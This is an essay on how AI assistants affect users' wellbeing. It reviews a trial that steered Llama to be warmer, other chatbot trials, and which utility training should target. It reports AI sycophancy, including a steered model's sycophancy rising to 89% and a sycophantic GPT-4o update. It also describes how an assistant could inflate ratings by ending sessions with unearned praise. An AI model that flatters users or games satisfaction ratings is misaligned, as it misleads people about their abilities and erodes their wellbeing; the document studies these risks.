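Researchers can also study delayed effects directly by randomly assigning people to different versions of an AI and following them for a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, making a chatbot warmer for some participants and colder for others. They suspected that people might like a companion-like AI less but want it more as the weeks passed, so they measured liking, wanting and wellbeing separately.

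### How liking and wanting come apart

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge introduced the distinction between *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting*, the drive to seek or continue it. *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals* (Berridge and Aldridge, 2008) connects the two with Kahneman's terms. Liking corresponds to experienced utility. Wanting, the pull that a reward or a reminder of it has on a person at a given moment, is one part of decision utility.

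The students who chose the longer cold-water trial misremembered the pain. Their choice was mistaken but rational by Berridge and Aldridge's definitions, because they picked the trial they expected to be less unpleasant. A choice is irrational in this sense only if decision utility exceeds predicted utility, meaning the person pursues something more strongly than their own expectations justify.

Berridge and Aldridge suggest that two patients with electrodes in their brains wanted stimulation without enjoying it. In the 1960s, a young man known as B-19 repeatedly pressed the button that activated his electrode, and protested when researchers took it away. His doctors wrote of "feelings of pleasure", but never quoted him saying that it felt good. Decades later, a woman stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and described mostly thirst and anxiety. Berridge and Aldridge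 admit that the records are sparse.

The evidence from rats is better because rats show liking in their faces, sticking out their tongues at a sweet taste and gaping at a bitter one. Cindy Wyvell, working with Berridge, trained rats to press a lever for sugar and separately taught them that a 30-second signal meant sugar was coming. She then stopped the sugar and gave some of the rats an injection of amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into a brain region involved in reward. The drug quadrupled the extra pressing that the signal triggered. Between signals, the treated rats pressed no more than the others, so the drug probably hadn't changed how much they expected to enjoy the sugar. The drug also didn't increase their facial reactions to the taste of sugar.

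Berridge puts this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary conscious desire. It can occur without a person being aware of it, so a questionnaire measures it only indirectly.

### Five versions of one model

Kirk and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that internally represents text as long lists of numbers. They collected pairs of replies in which one reply tried to build a relationship with the user and the other avoided doing so. They used these pairs to find a *steering vector*, a set of adjustments to the numbers that makes relationship-building replies more likely. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. They created five versions of the model by adding or subtracting the vector at full or half strength, or leaving it out.

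Written instructions could also have made the model warmer, but participants might have led it to stop following them. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model's score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that relied on written instructions dropped by about four points. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% between two settings slightly outside the range used in the trial. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking could therefore come from the model agreeing with participants.

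The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and race. Each participant talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional topics such as their health, career or relationships, and half debated government policy. Half had a version that remembered earlier conversations, but this memory made little difference to the results. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey roughly a month later.

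The trial's measures correspond only roughly to Kahneman's utilities.

| Measure | When | Closest kind of utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Before and after each emotional conversation | Instant utility, at two moments |
| How likeable and engaging the AI was | After each conversation | Remembered utility |
| How helpful the AI was | After each conversation | None, a judgment of quality |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Every Friday | Decision utility, indirectly |
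| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | Start and end of the month | Decision utility, as a stated intention |
| Whether to say goodbye to the AI | End of the month | Decision utility, as a choice |
| Anxiety, depression, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing | Start and end of the month | Experienced utility, in life as a whole |

Kirk and colleagues treat ratings of likeability and engagingness as measures of liking, and sadness at parting as a measure of wanting. Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can also be sad to lose something simply because they enjoy it.

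### The appeal of warmth fades

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. After the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from the rise. Each participant used only one version, so side-by-side comparison didn't exaggerate the large early lead.

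Over the month, people felt an average of 2.5 points better after talking to a warmer version than to a colder one, but the warmer versions' effect on mood also shrank with repetition. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the versions at any time, which suggests that people were getting used to the AI's manner rather than changing their minds about its usefulness.

This is a problem for training because developers usually collect preferences in single interactions. A person who compares two replies from an unfamiliar assistant is like a participant on the first day, when the relationship-seeking versions had their largest lead. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such preferences "systematically overestimate" people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. Hiring more raters would make the measure of first impressions more precise but wouldn't correct the overestimate,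 since each new rater would also be on their first day.

Suppose a change makes an assistant warmer but also makes its replies longer, and the extra length lowers its engagingness rating by 6 points every day. If the added warmth raises the rating by 11 points on the first day and 4 on the twentieth, the net effect is a gain of 5 points on the first day and a loss of 2 on the twentieth. A developer would make the change after a one-day test but reject it after a month of testing.

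Without such a drawback, the warmer versions would have won on either day. Later ratings would have weakened the incentive to build a relationship-seeking assistant, but not reversed it. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared after about 11 more conversations, but the trial ended too soon to show whether this would happen. If developers wait a month before asking for ratings, users who grow tired of the assistant may already have left, and those who remain will probably rate it higher. The trial mostly avoided this problem by paying people to stay.

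Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, offers one explanation of why first impressions could mislead. He proposes that liking gives the brain a quick, provisional estimate of something's long-run value, which later experience can cancel. A first-day rating would then reflect both a reaction to the conversation and a forecast of long-run value. The trial's ratings fit this account, but they would look the same if the novelty had simply worn off.

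Participants preferred the version with the vector at half strength to the one at full strength, perhaps because that much warmth seemed excessive coming from a machine. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama with the vector at 0.28 of full strength, fairly close to the most popular setting. The researchers suggest that training on short-term preferences may have caused this trend, but comparing finished models can't separate the effect of such training from that of developers' deliberate choices about tone.

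### Sadness at parting and the wish for more

The measures of wanting did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the four weeks, sadness at parting was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. At the end of the month, people who had used the warmer versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. A single session had no detectable effect on this intention a month later. Developers who replaced first-day ratings with a measure of whether people want to come back, such as the return visits that companies count, would therefore still have reason to choose a warmer assistant.

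Sadness also rose during the month, by 1.9 points a week across all versions and slightly faster for the warmer ones. Meanwhile, participants' sense of being connected to the AI and understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with healthy human relationships, in which attachment grows as the early excitement wears off. However, sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so their answers may reflect the approaching end more than a want that had been building for a month. The 6-point difference between versions is stronger evidence, because participants faced the same ending whichever version they had.

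The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on self-reported feelings. On the last day, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Even so, 44% of participants said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 points against 36). But the difference in goodbye rates between the warmer and colder versions was not statistically significant, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye, some of whom may just have been polite.

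The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. This fits the idea that attachment grows with use, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People who agree to talk to an AI every weekday may differ from those who agree to do it once.

### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can hide people who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend in liking and a trend in sadness for each participant.

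| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness at parting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Sadness at parting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23% in the upper right as showing signals of dependency. It is easy to read too much into that figure, because any upward or downward trend counted, however slight, and the jump in sadness in the last week probably moved many people into the upper row. Liking and wanting also moved in the same direction more often than in opposite directions. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28% would have shown both, rather than 23%.

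The comparison between versions is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to them. The share of people who ended up wanting the AI more and liking it less was about 4 percentage points higher with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones, or one extra person for every 23. The evidence for this increase was modest (one-sided p = .025). The difference was about 9 points, with stronger evidence (p = .002), between emotional conversations with a warmer version, the combination closest to real AI companionship, and political conversations with a colder one.

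### No detectable change in emotional or social health

After a month, people who had used the warmer and colder versions reported similar well-being on questionnaires. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, was 0.04, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. These ranges rule out all but small effects of warmth at this amount of use. Both groups talked to an AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether talking to one is better than not.

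People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, although at first they had found their conversations more engaging. Compared with the one-session group, the people who debated policy were better off and those who discussed emotions were about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial. This inference depends on the comparison with the one-session group, which was not randomized.

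The conversations were also short, and participants were paid to have them on a schedule. Someone who chooses to talk to a companion for three hours a night could react quite differently. But even a brief conversation can affect what people do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

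### Trials that compare a chatbot with something else

Other trials give better evidence about the effect of using a chatbot at all. The clearest benefits come from apps designed to improve mental health. In Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 486 American students either received an app called Flourish for six weeks or went without it. Its chatbot suggests activities such as complimenting someone or going for a walk. By the sixth week, students with the app scored a third of a standard deviation higher on positive feelings than the others, and their loneliness had fallen slightly faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. The students without the app had no substitute activity, so some of the benefit could come from expecting to be helped. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.

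Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to test a therapy chatbot called Therabot. Among people with depression who used it, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). That figure compares the same people before and after, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. The result is a reason not to generalize from Kirk and colleagues' trial to every emotional conversation with an AI, because their model was not trained for therapy and most of their participants were not patients.

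Trials of chatbots that only offer company have found less benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. After one week and after two, the Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and for someone to talk to, but this difference had disappeared by the end. Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also believed it had done more good for their relationships, but their social health scores were no better. If asked whether Replika helped them, these users would have given favorable ratings that a separate measure did not support.

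The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. A rating at the end of each chat would have captured the improvement in mood but missed the lack of any lasting effect. The students who had texted a person were also the most likely to keep up the habit afterwards, followed by Sam's users, so in this case people's later behavior pointed to the option that had helped.

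### Heavier use and lost contact with other people

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length to Kirk and colleagues', in which 981 people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that people who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might both feel lonely and talk to ChatGPT for longer. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could also explain the drop.

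The same uncertainty applies to *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still using chatbots intensively spent less time with other people in person and reported lower wellbeing, though the statistical links were small. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot.

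*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that an AI can affect how people see their relationships. It reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, participants who talked to a sycophantic AI for three weeks became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When people could choose among several response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, rather than because its advice was better. A developer who trained a model on those choices would be favoring the style that had made people less satisfied with their real social interactions.

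Most people use assistants for practical tasks, and even that may make them lonelier and lead them to see others less often. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. A random half stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day. Compared with one day, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, and people saw others in person more often. Their working hours, mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later, the two groups still differed in loneliness.

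The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. The study excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to those who depend on it most. Among those who stopped for two weeks, 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. But some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. If they had asked ChatGPT instead, they could have accurately rated its answer five stars, but the rating would not have accounted for the conversation they missed.

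## Which utility should an assistant be trained on?

Anyone who counts that missed conversation as a loss is judging that talking to a friend is worth more than a quick answer from ChatGPT. Experiments can show which utility a rating measures, but not which one an assistant should increase. Decision utility, experienced utility and remembered utility all have defenders, and some AI researchers think none of the three is the right target.

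### One pupil and two tutors

Suppose a pupil has half an hour of algebra homework and can use either of two AI tutors. The first gives every answer with a short explanation. The second gives only hints, so the pupil struggles for 20 minutes before understanding the method, and the last ten minutes go well. The table uses invented figures for how the pupil feels in each minute, where zero is neutral.

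| | Tutor that gives answers | Tutor that gives hints |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in each minute | +2 for 30 minutes | −1 for 20 minutes, then +3 for 10 |
| Total utility of the session | 60 | 10 |
| Peak-end average | 2 | 3 |
| Pupil can solve a new problem alone | No | Yes |

The answers score much higher on total utility. The hints score higher on remembered utility if the pupil's memory follows the peak-end rule. But if the session had stopped after 20 minutes, with the pupil still stuck, the hints would have had a peak-end average of −1 and scored lower on that measure too. Decision utility depends on when the pupil chooses. At ten in the evening most pupils would probably take the answers, though the same pupils might ask for hints a week before an exam.

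None of these figures includes the last row of the table, even though it is the main reason teachers set homework. In the Turkish school experiment, pupils who practiced with an ordinary chatbot solved more exercises but then did worse in the exam, which shows that the conflict can be real.

### Respect for people's choices

A common argument for decision utility is that people generally know what is good for them. Kahneman and colleagues thought economists were too confident of this. The cold-water students, for example, chose avoidable pain. People also misjudge lasting changes. Most are surprised that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not particularly happy. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people imagine the moment of becoming paraplegic and use it to judge the years that follow. A pupil who imagines only the first frustrating minutes with the second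 tutor could make a similar mistake.

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, replies that the evidence for such mistakes is weaker than it appears. To call a choice mistaken, researchers often need to know what the person would have chosen with a better memory or a better forecast, and they rarely do. Mitrouchev also cites a 2017 study in which Akay and colleagues compared British households' choices with their reported well-being and found that most people's decisions were consistent with maximizing it. But survey reports of well-being are usually overall judgments, so the agreement doesn't show that people's choices produce the most pleasant moments. And in the cold-water experiment, researchers don't have to guess what the students would otherwise have chosen, because the long trial contained everything in the short one plus more pain.

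Even so, Kahneman and colleagues wrote that their point was "not to support paternalism" but to reject one of the usual arguments against it. They thought a sounder case for leaving people alone rested on the value of freedom and the high risk that anyone with the power to coerce will abuse it.

That risk applies to AI companies in a milder form, because an assistant can't force anyone to follow its advice and users can switch to another. But a company that trains its assistant on its own idea of what is good for people decides for all its users at once, and it has commercial interests. It could persuade itself, for instance, that long conversations are good for lonely people. Users would find it hard to object, because they never see the answers that training has made less likely.

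The argument from freedom is a good reason to let the pupil pick a tutor, but a much weaker reason to train on preference ratings. The argument applies to people's choices about their own affairs, whereas RLHF uses many raters' choices to set how the assistant treats everyone. If most raters prefer complete answers, a pupil who wants hints gets complete answers by default. An assistant that asked the pupil which kind of help they wanted, and then gave it, would respect their choice more than one trained on other people's choices.

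### Counting how people feel

The amnesic patient is the clearest example of the case for experienced utility. He has no preference between his toasters because he can't remember that the left one shocks him, but a friend who knew about the shock would still unplug it.

Total utility also corrects a bias toward the present. People deciding what to do tonight give extra weight to tonight, which makes habits with immediate benefits and later harms look better than they are. Total utility gives a minute next year the same weight as a minute now. Kahneman and colleagues recommended this as a rule of personal prudence and as a principle for social planning.

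They make this recommendation on the condition that a separate value judgment first establishes that feelings are what matter. This judgment is often easy to make for a medical procedure, since patients who will get the same diagnosis either way want as little pain as possible. It is much harder to make for algebra homework, because teachers don't set it for pupils' enjoyment.

The total for an episode can show whether the episode was good for someone only if at least two conditions hold. First, the measure must capture everything relevant about each moment. Mitrouchev calls this requirement inclusiveness and lists it as the theory's first axiom. A dial that a patient turns to report pain may miss the patient's fear or hope. A pupil who reports how pleasant the homework is may mention the frustration but leave out a growing interest in the problem. In principle, a better questionnaire could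 fix this.

The second requirement is that the episode be independent of the rest of the person's life, so that it would add the same utility whatever came before or after. Few episodes meet this requirement. Even a colonoscopy may not, because patients who remembered theirs more favorably were more likely to come back for another. A tutoring session doesn't meet it, since its purpose is to change how later lessons and exams go.

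One remedy is to measure for longer. In the table, the tutor that gives hints is 50 points behind. If understanding the method makes later lessons one point per minute more pleasant, 50 minutes of those lessons make up the difference, and a term of them puts that tutor far ahead. This remedy is demanding for a developer, who must follow pupils for months and work out which of their later feelings are due to the tutor.

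A longer record also counts a skill only through the feelings it leads to. Suppose the pupil gives up mathematics the following week and never uses algebra again. Total utility then favors the tutor that gave the answers, however long the measurement lasts. Some people will accept that result, but others will say that the pupil was still better off for having understood something. They value the ability itself, so measuring feelings cannot settle the disagreement.

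### Does it matter when a feeling occurs?

Mitrouchev has two objections to how total utility is calculated. The first is to separability, the assumption that one can add up moments without regard to their order. In Mitrouchev's example, the order changes the total. A man who plays football and then has a beer rates the game 6 and the beer 7, a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he rates it 5, and running on a full stomach lowers his rating of the game to −3, a total of 2.

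As with tennis and the strenuous walk, Kahneman's answer is that the ratings already include any effect of the order. In a thought experiment from 2000, he described a person who wins $500 and $10,000 and then suddenly dies. Winning the smaller prize first is better, because $500 is more enjoyable before winning $10,000. But if we know only that the person had two pleasures of given strengths just before dying, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first.

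This reply defends the formula convincingly, and John's two totals fit it, since each is the sum of the ratings he gave. But the example shows that nobody can assign a fixed value to a beer, or to a tutor's hint, and add it to the values of other events. Mitrouchev suggests requiring enough time between episodes that one doesn't affect how the next feels. That would help with football and beer, but not with teaching, whose effects are supposed to last.

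The second objection is to time neutrality, the rule that every moment counts equally. Mitrouchev describes someone who feels −2 when getting up for work and 7 when playing with the cat in the evening, and who gives the evening more weight because that is the part of the day they value. But the evening already has the higher rating, so giving it extra weight counts the same advantage twice.

The philosopher Derek Parfit defended time neutrality in 1984 by imagining a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, and Parfit thought this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. Parfit accepted that a person can have good reasons for choosing the worse of two pains, such as wanting to become tougher or strengthen their will. Mitrouchev asks whether people always need a reason, or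 whether a desire alone is enough.

The pupil who accepts 20 bad minutes to learn algebra has a reason of the kind Parfit allowed. That reason doesn't depend on when the minutes occur, so it is compatible with time neutrality. It is an objection to the view that only feelings matter, but Kahneman and colleagues never claimed that.

### Living by memory

The argument for remembered utility is that memories outlast experiences. People take photographs on holiday and buy souvenirs to enjoy the trip for years, and they plan the next one with the memory in mind. Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden acknowledged in 2005 that one can see a life as a stock of good and bad memories. The life with the most valuable stock may not have the most pleasant moments.

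In a 2018 interview with Amir Mandel for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, which Mitrouchev quotes at length, Kahneman said he had gradually become convinced that people don't want to be happy in his sense of the word, which refers to what they experience here and now. "They want to be satisfied with their life", he said, and they judge this by what they remember and the story they tell about themselves. He still thought experienced happiness was important, but said most people were not interested in it.

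Research on unemployment illustrates the difference. In 2010 Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed people felt about as good over an average day as people with jobs. They enjoyed each activity less than employed people did, but they spent no time at work, which most people enjoy less than their free time. Yet unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives, and many try hard to find a job. Someone who looked only at their moment-by-moment feelings would conclude that a job would do little for them.

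Kahneman's change of mind gives less support to end-of-session ratings than one might expect. He was talking about satisfaction with a whole life, whereas a user who gives a chat five stars is evaluating half an hour of it. The pupil might give the answers five stars every evening and still be dissatisfied at 18 with how little they learned. Kahneman was also describing what people want. That tells us what an assistant should aim for only if we assume that it should give people what they want, which is the main idea behind decision utility.

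Mitrouchev draws the stronger conclusion that memory should take priority even over pain. On this view, if a patient has had both a short colonoscopy and a longer one with a milder ending, and remembers the longer one as less unpleasant, a doctor choosing which to repeat should pick the longer one, because the memory is what matters to the patient. Redelmeier and Kahneman had left the question open in 1996, writing that clinicians may need to decide whether to optimize patients' experiences or their memories.

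Memory can be given some weight without deciding everything, because remembering is itself an experience. A better memory adds to total utility whenever the person recalls it. Mitrouchev discusses this possibility and credits a remark about it to the economist Peter Wakker, one of Kahneman's coauthors in 1997. In the cold-water experiment, the extra half minute added about 190 points of pain. If recalling the long trial is one point less unpleasant than recalling the short one, a student would have to spend a little over three minutes in total recalling it to offset that pain. People might plausibly spend that long remembering a painful medical procedure or a wedding, but few would for a chat about a tax form.

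A more serious problem is that an assistant can improve how a pupil remembers a session without improving anything else. It can end every session with praise, or tell the pupil that they have mastered a method they can't use. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point in 1974 by imagining a machine that would give people any pleasant experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to be connected, and Nozick thought this was because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing so. Similarly, a pupil who wrongly believes they can do algebra has the feeling of competence without the skill, and will find this out when they take the exam.

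### Standards for a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating people's preferences as the target. One reason it gives is that preferences can change without people having learned anything. People can come to want whatever an oppressive or addictive environment offers. A pupil who has used the first tutor for a year may have lost patience with hints. If the developer then trains the tutor on the pupil's current preferences, the tutor is rewarded for satisfying a preference it helped to create.

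One possible correction is to train the assistant on what the person would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It works for a pupil who doesn't know that hints lead to better exam results. It fails when someone's values themselves have changed, because the earlier and later preferences may both be fully informed, so information alone can't determine which one the assistant should serve.

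They propose instead that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role. A system with a narrow job, such as tutoring, should meet the standards for that job, and a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It gives weight to the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people and may refuse to help harm them.

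Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works partly in this way, although developers describe it as learning preferences. A rater who says which response better follows the instructions is judging how good the responses are of their kind. Similarly, a driving examiner's mark is evidence of how well the candidate drives and has little to do with whether the examiner enjoyed the trip. This fits NVIDIA's raters, who had to justify their choices, much better than it fits people who add a heart to a chatbot's goodbye.

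They don't reject single scores altogether. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving math homework, they say, people usually know how to trade one value against another. The two tutors make the homework example doubtful. How much a complete answer is worth depends on whether the pupil wants to learn the method or only to hand in the work, and raters who see just the problem and two solutions can't tell which.

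A defender of preferences could reply that if people choose the standards, the assistant is still following their preferences about how assistants in general should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, but they treat people's stated preferences as information about what matters, and a majority can be wrong about that. For example, even if most users said they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, it could still be right to give the copyright holders a veto. On questions of harm, the judgments of those most at risk could count for more than other people's.

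This answers the objection in principle, but the developer usually writes the standards and chooses the raters, so the risk of abuse that Kahneman and colleagues saw in paternalism remains. Published standards at least give outsiders something to criticize. Standards can also conflict, as when respect for the pupil's wishes favors giving the answer but concern for the pupil's education favors the hint. A human tutor knows which the job requires, but it is often unclear whether a general-purpose assistant is acting as a tutor.

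Standards do not remove the need to measure results. A rater can check whether a tutor gave hints, but only a later test can show whether the pupil learned from them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

Both companies publish documents describing how their assistants should behave, and both documents appeal to more than one kind of utility. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) calls the assistant a tool and aims to "maximize users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool", as far as is safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, it lets users override as many of its rules as possible, even implicitly. This appeals to decision utility, specifically to the user's own choices, which other people's ratings can't replace.

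Other passages go beyond what the user asks for. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the February 2025 version allowed the assistant to push back politely when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". That phrase could refer to the user's feelings, later judgment or abilities, so it doesn't identify one utility. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the company's models to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own best decisions. This standard is based on a role, much like the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, though its purpose is to improve people's choices.

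OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies, among other things, how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. Correcting a false premise makes a response more accurate, but a user attached to the premise may well give the correction a thumbs-down.

A written aim doesn't by itself determine what training rewards. *SpecEval* (2025) uses the sycophantic GPT-4o update as its example, because OpenAI describes sycophancy as "something the Model Spec explicitly discourages".

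*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) discusses flattery and reliance at more length. It says Claude should consider "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as what the user wants right now. Flourishing is a broader idea than any of the three utilities. It resembles Aristotle's view, which Mitrouchev suggests as an alternative to Bentham's. Aristotle held that friendship and taking part in public life belong to a good life, and that pleasure is at most one part of it. On that view, the pupil's ability to do algebra could count even if it never led to a pleasant moment.

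Another passage says that people should leave their conversations with Claude "feeling better off". Taken alone, this standard is close to remembered utility at the end of a session and has the same weakness. The Turkish pupils did not think they had learned less, so they could easily have left each session feeling better off.

Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Returning is a choice, so it reflects decision utility, but it meets this standard only when people have a good reason to return. A developer who only counts return visits therefore can't tell whether an assistant meets the standard.

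The constitution relies on what people have long recognized as good or bad company, and describes flattery and manipulation as corrosive and moralizing as disrespectful. Amanda Askell, one of its lead authors, made the same two points in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), saying that telling someone a hard truth can be a way of caring for them, and that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". These are standards for the assistant's role, and an answer can meet them even if the user dislikes it at the time.

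The passage on reliance comes closest to settling the case of the two tutors. Askell and colleagues write that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said that they want to improve. The standard is the choice a person would make after thinking about it, which is close to the informed preference that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a partial solution.

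By this standard, a pupil who says they want to pass the exam should get hints, and an accountant who needs one equation solved should get the answer. If the user hasn't said what the answer is for, Claude has to infer it or ask. Training on this standard is harder than applying it, because a rating at the end of the session records what the pupil thinks before the exam. A rating after the exam would be a better guide to what they endorse on reflection, if they can tell how much the tutoring contributed to their result.
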